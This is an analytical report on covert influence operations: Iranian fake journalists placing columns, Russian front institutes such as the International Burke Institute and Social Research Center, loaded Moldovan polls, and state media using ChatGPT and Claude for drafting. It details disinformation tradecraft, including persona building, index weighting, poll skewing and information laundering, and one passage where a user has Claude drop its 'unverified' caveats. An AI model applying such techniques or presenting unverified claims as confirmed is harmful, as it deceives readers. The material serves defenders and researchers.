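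Opinion editors publish guidelines for contributors, and most freelancers find it tedious to adapt an article to each set. The Iranian team gave ChatGPT a draft, asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's guidelines, approved the suggested changes and then requested a covering email to pitch the article to the editor. The team could repeat this for the next outlet with almost no effort, so a rejection hardly mattered.

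The editor's decision to publish is the one step the operators couldn't do themselves. Busy editors rely on quick signs, such as clean English and an argument that suits their readers, and a language model can supply both. These signs never showed that an author existed, but their absence used to expose careless operators. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

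AI may also have made the text search that CounterPunch used to catch Donovan ineffective. A team with a language model has little reason to reuse an article word for word under a second name when the model can reword it in seconds.

### Seven journalists

The invented writers were Alice Johnson, Jenny Williams, Michael Harrison, Sophia Gonzalez, Ericka Feusier, Noah Lamington and Ervin B. Hoskins. Most were supposedly American freelancers interested in international affairs, human rights or conflict, though Lamington was said to live in New Zealand. ChatGPT wrote Harrison's professional biography. Harrison had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook, and Hoskins had profiles on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An editor who searched for either name would have found a biography, some earlier articles and several consistent profiles.

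Editors could also have checked the platforms' transparency information on Hoskins's accounts, which pointed to Iran. Meta removed his Instagram account in August 2026, but articles under the seven names kept appearing until October. Iran Journal reports that the name Michael Harrison had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The name is common, so the match would have been weak evidence.

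OpenAI did not name the publications, but reporters quickly found many of them. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since taken down the author pages. Those articles make up more than a fifth of the total. The Jerusalem Post, in *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026), found Feusier in Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and the IA Forum, writing about insecurity in Iraq and unemployment in the United States. It also found Gonzalez in the News Register and Lamington in International Policy Digest, with a piece on Benjamin Netanyahu's political trouble.

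The "Raphael Badani" network had already fooled International Policy Digest, and "Oliver Taylor" had fooled the Jerusalem Post. Being fooled once evidently doesn't stop an outlet from being fooled again, perhaps because small outlets depend on unpaid contributors and so can't be too suspicious of them.

The best-documented placement was in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, which printed a column by Hoskins warning Americans about the consequences of the war. The Washington Post traced how it got there, and Mina retells the story. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, received the column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. He thought it was thoughtful and right for his readers, and he didn't check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice hadn't confirmed that Hoskins existed and didn't know he was invented.

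PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions. This addresses only part of the problem, because the new rules wouldn't have applied if a person in Iran had written the column without AI under Hoskins's invented byline.

One persona posted on the American progressive site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before they appear. The section's rules prohibit "Pretending to be someone you're not," but the persona's posts were still up when NPR reported the case.

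The Jerusalem Post called the articles "hoaxes", which goes too far for some of them. As Mina points out, a column can make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while concealing who commissioned it, and Adlerstein may well have been right about the quality of the argument. But a warning about the war that looks like one citizen's worry when an American freelancer writes it looks like one side's case when it comes from a paid team in Iran. Readers would want to know the source even if they ended up agreeing with the warning.

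### Did AI get more articles published?

The Iranian team's output can be compared with that of two earlier operations that placed articles without language models.

| Operation | Invented authors | Articles found | Where they ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Donovan, 2016–17 | 1 | 28 | More than a dozen sites |
| The "Raphael Badani" network, 2019–20 | At least 19 | More than 90 | 46 publications |
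| Bogus Bylines, 2025–26 | 7 | Nearly 100 | About a dozen outlets |

The number of outlets involved in Bogus Bylines is uncertain. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, gives roughly a dozen, Mina gives more than a dozen, and the Washington Post gives at least 20, according to Newsroom America. Reprints may explain some of the difference.

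Even at 20 outlets, the Iranian team did no better than the people behind "Badani", who placed about as many articles in more than twice as many publications, and did so in about a year instead of fifteen months. Donovan published twice as many articles as the average Iranian persona. These totals include only what investigators found, and nobody knows how many pitches editors turned down. Still, they are what one would expect if this kind of operation is limited by how many editors accept its articles, which writing faster does little to change.

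If that's right, AI let a team with weaker English, or fewer people, match what a more fluent team could do in 2020. This is an inference, because nobody has published the size of either team. OpenAI says its two October cases, one Russian and one Iranian, "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. But OpenAI sells the model, so it has an interest in calling AI's contribution modest. Linvill, who has no such interest, thinks AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it made the language authentic enough to print. OpenAI and Linvill can both be right, since the Iranians could have needed the help badly and still only matched their predecessors.

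Others had placed AI-assisted text in outside publications before the Iranian team did. In *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025), OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that used its models to write long articles in Spanish, which news sites in Latin America then published. Almost all the sites credited the articles to an individual, and some connected that individual to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. Those credits gave readers something to look up, which Hoskins's byline did not give the reader in Florida.

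### The comments nobody read

Alongside the articles, the Iranian team had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments portrayed Iran as a victim resisting pressure, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). A smaller share dealt with American domestic politics.

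Antoniuk reports relatively few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale and the articles in Category 4. The same team used the same model over the same war, so comparing the two is about as close to a controlled comparison as a real operation is likely to allow.

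Earlier Iranian operations that OpenAI disrupted relied on social media and web articles and, like the comments, drew little attention. OpenAI saw no sign that the operation described in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) had reached a meaningful audience. In January 2025 OpenAI examined another, whose X account had 157 followers and followed 895, and rated it at the low end of Category 2. By contrast, one of the outlets that carried the Bogus Bylines articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. The earlier operators also had AI, but they did not have access to another publisher's readers.

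Ben Nimmo, by then working at OpenAI, said in May 2024 that an operator can generate the content, but without a credible way of putting it in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across", according to Michigan Public. OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations, and says those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

The Category 4 rating needs some care to interpret because OpenAI describes these outlets as small and medium-sized. A post in an open community section is closer to a blog entry than a newspaper column, though the Port St. Joe Star is a real newspaper.

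### Who was paying

OpenAI thinks the activity looked like a commercial operator's campaign for hire, but could not identify the operator. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Jerusalem Post made a much stronger claim in its opening line, that "Iran used artificial intelligence" to do this. The Iranian state is an obvious candidate for the client, but nobody has publicly shown that it was.

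A commercial operator would also help explain the comments. The team also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports, and according to the Jerusalem Post, OpenAI found that both the Iranian and the Russian operators used "questionable or outright deceitful" methods to exaggerate their effectiveness. A contractor has to show the client something, and batches of comments are easy to make and count. Posting them could benefit the contractor even if no one replied, as long as the client didn't ask about replies.

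### Sites that accept everything

An operator who owns a website can publish many articles there without an editor's approval. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a network belonging to a French agency, which it tracks as GTG-54002. The network published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages across about 70 sites, under the names of invented journalists, but almost nobody read them.

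On a site that the operator controls, an invented byline only has to make the page look like news, and a name is usually enough. Hoskins, by contrast, needed a biography and social media profiles because an editor might look him up.

Commercial firms seem drawn to this model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes accounts from Russia that generated content in English, French and Russian for websites and social media accounts, targeting Ukraine and the West. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a marketing company.

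The best evidence on what AI does for such a site comes from DCWeekly, which looked like an American news outlet and had ties to Russia. In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Wack and colleagues, a Clemson team that includes Linvill, compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted generative AI. After the switch, it published more, on a wider range of subjects. In their survey experiment, people found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

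The first result comes from a single site, DCWeekly. If its backers hired more people or raised the budget at around the same time, those changes caused some of the growth. The persuasion result is easier to trust, but researchers had asked the participants to read the articles, and readers on the open web have to find them first.

### More articles, more readers

Total readership is the number of articles published multiplied by the average number of readers per article. At DCWeekly, AI increased the number of articles without making the writing worse. Neither the DCWeekly study nor the French network gives any reason to think AI increases the average number of readers per article.

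A hypothetical calculation shows how much an outlet's audience matters. Suppose each of the French network's 8,913 articles found only two real readers, for a total of 17,826. Suppose also that the outlet with nearly two million Facebook followers shared one column by an Iranian persona. If Facebook showed the post to 1% of those followers and 5% of the people who saw it opened the column, it would get about 1,000 readers. Eighteen such columns would match the French network's total.

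The figures of two readers, one in a hundred and one in twenty are all guesses, and most of the Iranian articles ran in smaller outlets than the one in the example. But the guesses would have to be far off to change the conclusion, since each column in the example reaches as many readers as 500 of the network's articles. If AI let the French agency double its output, the agency would gain at most 17,826 more readers, and probably fewer, because many of the new articles would reach the same few visitors. The Iranians could gain as many by persuading editors at a large outlet to run eighteen more columns.

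The one decent argument for the big network is that search engines and chatbots can pick up pages no person has visited. An operator might publish thousands of articles for them to find, and readership would then be the wrong measure of success. This would still be a poor use of an invented journalist, whose name is there to reassure human readers.

### Writing to one person at a time

Operators can also use a persona without publishing anything. In 2025 OpenAI reported on operators who posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts to contact their targets directly. A private message doesn't have to get past an editor, and the operator chooses who receives it. People expect journalists to ask for their opinions and analysts to ask about their work, so a false byline may help operators gather information as well as spread a message.

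A language model makes it much easier to keep up a correspondence like this, which requires prompt replies in a foreign language and a consistent character. It can also imitate a real person. Mina recounts a September 2026 investigation in which Anthropic described an operator who gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted impersonation. Unlike the invented Hoskins, the activist was a real person whose acquaintances already had reasons to trust him. The Iran-related cases that Mina discusses involved different actors, some of them political adversaries, so the people behind the false activist were not necessarily behind the false journalists.

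## Building a research institute around the experts

"Ervin B. Hoskins", the invented freelancer whose column ran in Florida, had a biography and four social media profiles but no employer, so an editor who doubted him had nobody else to ask. Some operators get around this problem by creating a front institute, which they secretly control and present as an independent research body. In August 2026, OpenAI and Meta exposed one that claimed to be in Israel. Meta's report that month also described a sham polling institute aimed at Moldova, and in October OpenAI exposed a research centre in Latin America whose researchers were real people doing real work.

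### What an institute adds

Readers judge an unfamiliar expert by their employer. Most people can name only a few think tanks, so a "senior analyst" at an institute they have never heard of sounds normal. The persona "Alice Donovan" had to win over an editor for nearly every article, but an institute with its own website can publish its invented analysts itself and give each of them a list of publications in an afternoon.

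Invented staff can also vouch for one another. Suppose an operator creates five analysts who cite each other's papers and appear together on a staff page. Someone checking one of them finds four colleagues, the staff page and an email address that gets replies, which seem like six separate confirmations. All six come from the same operator, so they are no better evidence than the analyst's own claims.

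An institute can also produce data. A newspaper that would not print an unknown analyst's opinion that France has lost its independence might well print that France has dropped four places in a sovereignty index, because a ranking looks like a measurement. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* makes a similar point about social media, where users can share a "study" or an index instead of an openly pro-Kremlin post.

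If a reporter exposes one analyst, the institute can delete that analyst's page and keep operating. Even a defunct institute's name has some value, since the Indian news agency ANI was still quoting the think tank IFFRAS years after it had dissolved.

But an institute also gives outsiders more to check, including its domain registration, street address and list of experts. If the experts are real, a reporter can phone them.

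### The International Burke Institute

Someone registered the website of the International Burke Institute in February 2025. The site gave a street address in Israel and described the institute as an "expert community", but it stayed empty for months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked archived copies for Fortune and found nothing published before October 2025. However, OpenAI found articles on the site dated September 2025. The archive may have missed a few pages, or someone may have backdated the articles to make the institute look a little older.

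By July 2026 the people listed on the site included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, had no connection with the institute, like the unwitting experts from the Council on Foreign Relations. The site offered for download an article she had written for a Canadian research centre. She told Fortune that the situation was "really disturbing".

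Some of the experts could not have agreed to take part. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Shlomo Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, and Jiang Ping, a Chinese legal scholar, died before the institute existed. The Indian Chronicles network had similarly used the late Louis Sohn at the UN.

OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some were years old, and some carried the wrong author's name. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, had written about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor for Cambridge University Press, and the institute credited his article to a professor at Nottingham who studies South Asian politics. Less plausibly, it credited a paper on migration governance from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, to Kate Howell, a professor of food chemistry in Australia.

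According to OpenAI, the operators wanted authentic material on the site but also wanted to hide where it came from. That may be right in general, but the Howell case looks more like a mistake. One of the paper's three real authors is Kate Hooper. The site described Howell as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute and illustrated her page with a photograph from a 2017 conference speaker's page. Whoever built the page had apparently searched for Kate Hooper and found a different Kate. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the credit to Hooper, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

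Copying a paper seems an odd choice when a language model can write a passable one in a minute, but it does give the institute good work to display. A specialist who opened the migration article would have found competent research with real references. However, anyone who pastes a sentence of it into a search engine can find the original. The operators presumably expected visitors to look only at the list of titles.

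### The sovereignty index

The copied scholarship made the site look respectable, while the institute's political message appeared in separate reports on individual countries and comparisons between pairs of them. These used a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that, according to Meta, purportedly measured how independent states really are. The index supported the operation's story that certain countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union.

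The reports were far less scholarly than the articles around them. One compared France to a safe full of historical capital that was "being sold off in parts". Another called for German politicians loyal to the German people instead of to company directors in New York. A reader who came to the site through the migration paper might have noticed the change of tone.

An index makes it easy to produce many articles, because every pair of countries makes a new comparison. The 27 members of the European Union alone give 27 × 26 ÷ 2 = 351 possible pairs, and one of the institute's titles compared Slovakia with Italy. Every comparison can be repeated with each new edition of the scores.

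An institute can also easily get the ranking it wants without falsifying any figures, by choosing how much weight to give each part of its index. OpenAI and Meta don't explain how the institute calculated its scores, but an invented example shows how much the weights matter. A sovereignty index might combine two scores from 0 to 100, one for military independence and one for how far citizens can hold their government to account. Country A, which belongs to a military alliance and has free courts, scores 30 and 90. Country B, which has neither, scores 90 and 30. With equal weights, both countries get 60. If military independence gets 70 per cent of the weight, A gets 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48 and B gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. B's score is now 50 per cent higher than A's, and the only change is in the weights, which express an opinion about what sovereignty is.

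Honest indices have this problem too, and their creators deal with it by publishing the weights under their own names so that critics can redo the calculation. The International Burke Institute does not name a founder or leader, as Jessica Brandt notes in her analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

The index may have been less crude than its purpose suggests. OpenAI says it cast Russia in a favourable light, and Ynetnews says it gave lower scores to Western countries, including the United States. But in one of the reports that OpenAI quotes, the United States had the world's highest score when Donald Trump flew to China, where he supposedly gave up some of its sovereignty. Perhaps the scores changed between editions. If the institute did rank the United States first, that was shrewd, because most Western readers would have been suspicious of a table with Russia at the top.

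### Invented analysts and planted papers

Besides using real scholars on its website, the operation ran the invented Instagram analysts, whose AI-generated portraits matched their videos. These analysts could say things that Fukuyama would not, and nobody could contact them with questions.

According to Meta, the people behind the network also tried to post fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting platforms. Researchers use these platforms to share papers, often before any journal has reviewed them, and the platforms' checks on authors vary. A paper posted there gets a stable link and appears beside real scholarship, so students and search engines may find it with no sign of the institute behind it. Meta doesn't name the platforms or say how many papers they accepted.

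The operation put real papers on its own site under the wrong names, and it put fake papers on real sites under invented names. In both cases, the genuine part made the false part look more credible.

### What AI made, and what it didn't

News coverage tended to treat the case as an AI-built think tank, and Ynetnews reports that the operators used ChatGPT to draft comments and articles. But OpenAI, which could see the operators' accounts, says its models did not generate the articles on the site or the country reports.

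The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram promoting the institute's articles. Some went out under the institute's name and others under the names of apparently ordinary users who did little except share its work. The operators also had ChatGPT write replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator produced German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including that one, and asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

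Meta saw a different part of the operation, in which the operators used AI to generate research articles as well as faces for the invented analysts. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's covers only its own models and the operators could have used another company's models for the rest. A person, another company's model or both may therefore have written the country reports. Some of the site's articles read like machine translations of drafts by a Slavic speaker.

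People apparently did the rest, including registering the site, copying the articles and collecting the names and photographs. A handful of real individuals in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. None of this required generative AI, and a patient team could have built the same website in 2015. The operators used AI to advertise the site in fluent English and to create staff who could talk on camera.

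### Four hundred followers and a rebuttal

The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, and typical posts got few views. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. The network had spent at least $16 on advertising on Meta's platforms for each of its roughly 400 followers, though the adverts may also have reached people who didn't follow it.

The Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Der Spiegel put "Lahme Ente" at about 20,000. But only some of these channels posted about the institute, and only occasionally, so their follower counts don't measure its readership. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which seems fair for the whole network but high for the institute alone.

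OpenAI argues that the infrastructure matters more than the audience because operators could expand it later, and Brandt agrees. Their argument has some merit, since the site had been publishing for about ten months before OpenAI reported it. But the infrastructure was flimsy, because a single text search could expose most of the sampled articles and a call to one listed expert could expose the list. Expanding it would have attracted people who make such checks.

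The institute responded to a Le Monde report on OpenAI's findings by insisting that it was a legitimate think tank. It argued that third parties' use of its work "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation, coordination, funding" or a common purpose.

This reasoning is sound, because anyone can promote anyone's website, and OpenAI says it can't determine how the individuals in Israel, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. Der Spiegel found online evidence linking the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry, and neither organisation answered the magazine's questions. Meta goes further than OpenAI and says the network's operators created the think tank.

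The rebuttal defends the institute only against the charge of having Russian ties. According to Brandt, the statement did not address the site's claim that UNICEF was a partner, which UNICEF denied. Nobody signed the statement. A real think tank accused of being a sham could settle the matter by producing its director, but the institute did not explain the copied articles and kept publishing.

### The Social Research Center

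On 8 October 2026, in the same report as the Iranian bylines, OpenAI described a Russian operation that it named "Dark Clark". The operators ran a second front institute, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager, "Mia Clark", but its researchers were real. Antoniuk reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region.

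Mia Clark hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research, and concluded that the staff worked in good faith and did not know their employers were Russian. OpenAI called this "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

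Some of the evidence that the researchers did not know whom they were working for comes from an unreliable source. According to NPR, the operators described recruiting unwitting researchers in internal reports they wrote with ChatGPT, and those reports contain false boasts about other things. But the articles exist, so somebody wrote them, and the operators had little reason to risk telling local freelancers the truth when a salary and a friendly email were enough to recruit them.

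Of the four kinds of expert, the centre's staff most resemble the paid expert whose backing stays hidden, except that the backing was hidden from the staff too. Jakob Segal could have guessed that the Stasi took an interest in him, but someone interviewing Indian shopkeepers in Lima for a platform about the Indian diaspora would have had little reason to suspect Russian involvement.

It isn't obvious what Russia gained from studies of the Indian diaspora. Much of the operation's other activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators may have chosen a harmless subject because it attracts honest recruits and gives them a reason to contact academics and officials. They might have meant to quietly add other topics once the centre was well known. Or the centre may have given them something respectable to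 report to their superiors. OpenAI compared it with a 2020 operation linked to the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose people posed as an independent news outlet.

### Why real research is harder to expose

A sceptical reader could have caught the deception on the Burke Institute's site in several ways. Its articles appear elsewhere under other names, some of the listed experts are dead, and others deny any involvement. These are all checks for something false in the research or its author.

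The same checks would have found nothing wrong at the Social Research Center. The authors existed and had written the articles themselves, and a text search would have found no earlier copy. A reporter who phoned one of them would have reached a real person who could discuss the interviews in detail and sincerely believed the centre was independent. An honest employee will vouch for the institute to anyone who asks, without the training a liar would need to sound as convincing, and a trained liar may still slip.

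Only the centre's stated ownership was false. Evidence of who owns a centre is in payment records, account logins and domain registrations, which editors and readers can't see. Most readers of a report look at the author's name and never ask who funds the publisher. OpenAI learned who was behind Mia Clark because the people running the persona had described the arrangement in their prompts, and the centre might still be publishing if they hadn't.

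Real staff do cost money every month and bring risks for the operator. Their emails, contracts and payment slips could end up in a newspaper, and one of them might ask to meet an invented colleague such as Mia Clark. Good-faith researchers also write what they find, so the hidden owner can choose their topics but can't easily dictate their conclusions. An operator who wants a study to blame Ukraine for something can publish it much more easily under an invented analyst's name.

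The papers copied onto the Burke site remain sound as the work of their real authors. The centre's research may also be sound, but nobody outside the operation knows which subjects Mia Clark refused or which findings she left out.

### Forged letters and real schools

Most of the centre's staff work was honest, and most of the deception happened elsewhere in Dark Clark. According to Antoniuk, the operators had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio clips, and some of this material appeared online. At least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Fakes made up a minority of the operators' requests to ChatGPT, which were mainly for reports to their superiors.

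The most successful forgery was an email that the operators say they sent to schools in May 2026 from an address that purported to belong to the education directorate in Lima, Peru. It told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. BlackSeaNews (2026), a Ukrainian site summarising other outlets, adds that the events were to last 10 to 15 minutes and mark an invented national day of cultural and linguistic diversity. According to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs.

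Peruvian and Polish media then carried stories about it. NPR found that the Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event at a school. After a Polish report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. According to BlackSeaNews, the fraud came to light only two months after the emails, when the Ukrainian embassy enquired and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

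BlackSeaNews describes a similar trick in Ecuador, where a forged directive told schools to organise a pledge of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the founder of the American private military company Blackwater. Some schools did, and the education minister publicly condemned it.

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, because a politician had responded in public. The articles and the politician's response are public, so the rating doesn't depend on the operators' own claims, which were unreliable. OpenAI warned that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny, and BlackSeaNews reports that they asked ChatGPT to look for real incidents they could pass off as their own. They also claimed credit for a fabricated story about President Javier Milei of Argentina buying Cartier collars for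 his dogs. Researchers had previously linked that story to a Russian network called Politology, which may or may not be the same organisation.

Nimmo's top category, Category 6, is for messages that spread until they cause something to happen. Here the schools acted first, because they believed they had received an order, and the message spread afterwards. One could still argue for Category 6, since the schools took concrete action and a ministry had to respond.

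The rating is based entirely on the hoax, not on the Social Research Center's work. The Straits Times describes the centre itself as a vehicle for covert activity against Ukraine, which may well have been the intention. But the episodes that got attention relied on forged messages from education authorities, and the centre's known output was on a different subject.

### A poll that makes its own news

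A polling institute doesn't need experts, since its authority comes from the public. Meta's August report describes a fictitious research institute, "vocepentru / rvm", which the operators used as a front for opinion surveys aimed at Moldova. The Slovak think tank GLOBSEC had drawn attention to it first. Meta attributes the campaign to ANO Dialog, the Moscow organisation behind the Armenian network with "Ani", working with a Russian public relations firm. The surveys often used emotionally charged, leading questions. The operators spread the results through adverts, which presented their own message as a statistic.

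Loaded wording is the obvious way to skew a poll. To take two invented examples, "Do you support closer ties with the European Union?" and "Should Moldovan families pay higher bills to please Brussels?" could produce very different percentages from the same population. A reader who sees only the result can't tell which question the pollsters asked.

Who answers a survey can distort its results just as much. Suppose 30 per cent of a country is angry with its government, and angry people are four times as likely as everyone else to fill in a survey about it. If 30 of every 100 people who see the survey are angry, it will get 120 answers from angry people for every 70 from the rest, so angry people will give 63 per cent of the answers (120 ÷ 190). The advert can then include the claim that nearly two thirds of respondents are angry, based entirely on real answers.

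Serious pollsters weight their samples to match the population and publish the question, the sample and the client. Political campaigns in democracies have also put out loaded surveys, but usually under the name of a party or lobby. A front institute hides the sponsor's name, which is the reader's best clue that a survey may be loaded.

The operators apparently used polls to measure opinion as well as to influence it. In the United States, the same campaign placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that accept payment for coverage, and promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him. At the same time, it distributed surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively. A contractor could show the results to a client as evidence that the articles were working.

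Meta removed 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups and 14 Instagram accounts in this campaign, which also targeted Ukraine and several African countries. The Pages had about 8,000 followers and the Instagram accounts about 900. These counts cover the whole campaign, so it is unknown how many of the followers were for the Moldovan polls. They also leave out people reached only through adverts.

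A separate Russian network also created fictitious opinion research pages. Meta connects some of its members to the former Internet Research Agency. The network targeted Ukraine, Moldova and countries in the Middle East and Africa. Its Pages had about 64,600 followers, and it spent about $27,600 on advertising.

### The three compared

| | International Burke Institute | Social Research Center | vocepentru / rvm |
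|---|---|---|---|
| People | Real scholars listed without consent, some of them dead; invented analysts on Instagram | Real researchers, apparently unaware of the owner; an invented manager | No experts mentioned |
| Research | 34 of 36 sampled articles copied; polemical country reports | More than 60 articles, many of them original | Surveys, often with leading questions |
| Data | A "sovereignty index" | None reported | Survey results, run as adverts |
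| Role of AI | Posts, replies and logos; faces, videos and supporting material for the invented analysts | Mostly reports to superiors; some forged documents and audio scripts | Meta says every network in its report used AI, but gives no details for this one |
| Reach | About 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 each; low Category 3 | Category 5 for the whole operation, because of the school hoax | About 8,000 followers on Facebook and 900 on Instagram for the whole campaign; no published rating |

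In all three cases, AI contributed least to the research. The Burke operators copied theirs, Mia Clark's operators paid people to do it, and the pollsters needed answers from actual Moldovans. Mia Clark's operators hired staff even though a model could have written 60 articles about the Indian diaspora for almost nothing. Perhaps they wanted the interviews and contacts that came with the articles, which a model couldn't supply.

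Judging by the table, building an institute also seems to be a slow way to acquire authority. The Burke site had only a few hundred followers after a year and a half online, when it was exposed. The Lima hoax needed only an email address and a plausible letter, because schools already follow instructions from the education directorate. However, a real directorate eventually hears about a letter sent in its name and can disown it, while an invented institute has nobody above it to object.

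## How state media and other outlets carry the message to an audience

The International Burke Institute had famous names on its website but hardly any followers. A fake expert needs an outlet with an audience to spread the message, and the options range from a global television channel to a chatbot that searches the web before answering.

### A sub-editor for Sputnik and RT

A state that owns a broadcaster already has an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company stopped. In one, GTG-24015, four accounts used Claude as an editorial desk for Russian state media. Anthropic has high confidence that their work went to state-owned or state-funded outlets.

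A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor took material directly from Telegram channels and had Claude write it up in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. The contractor also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented Kremlin-aligned stories as local commentary. An employee of a state-owned outlet, apparently RT, used Claude to write tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts based on material from Russian newswires, the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. This copy aired at least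 once.

Claude translated, cut and rephrased text for this operation, which did not need it to invent a person. Anthropic thinks this help let one employee produce far more than they could have alone. It is unknown how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. Anthropic matched only a few of Claude's texts to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was identical to what Claude wrote.

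### How one claim comes to look confirmed

The former editor's articles did not stay on one channel. Anthropic describes a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets that echoed the same story until it appeared to have several sources. This is information laundering, and it usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone puts the claim where its origin is hard to see, such as an anonymous Telegram channel or a fake video with a real magazine's logo.
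2. An editor rewrites it for the target audience and removes the sourcing and the doubts. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.
3. A second outlet runs the story under a slightly different headline. RIA Novosti did this with the Sputnik Moldova material.
4. Other sites copy the second outlet, as pro-Kremlin publications did with RIA's version.
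5. The first outlet can now point to all this coverage as support. The KGB did the same in 1985, when its telegram to the Bulgarians cited "facts" from the Indian press.

Three headlines reporting the same claim look the same to a reader whether or not each newsroom checked it, but they justify different levels of confidence. Suppose a newsroom that checks its stories is four times as likely to print a true claim as a false one, and a reader starts out thinking the claim is as likely true as not. One report from such a newsroom should move the reader to odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Three newsrooms that each checked independently should move the reader to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If the second and third newsrooms only copied the first, the reader should stay at 80 per cent. If they copied a newsroom that would have printed the claim whether or not it was true, the reader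 should stay at 50 per cent.

Readers can normally discount an article marked "Sputnik" because they can see its source. "Malaysia Pulse", a fake news site that Anthropic traced to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, republished articles from Sputnik, RIA, the Chinese state outlets Xinhua and CGTN, and TV BRICS, and presented them as independent Malaysian reporting. It also had Claude rewrite genuine Malaysian news several times and published the results under invented bylines. Anthropic found no sign that the operation had spread to real communities, and put it in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. Anthropic does not suggest that Moscow or Beijing requested this.

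An operator working for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, an Iranian state body, described the aim more openly, telling Claude that the role of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director".

### A radio station in Bangui

Foreign states can make their messages sound local by spreading them through local stations. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic in 2017. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, later took control of Wagner's influence branch, known as Politology. Leaked accounts for May 2024 show that Politology set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run the station.

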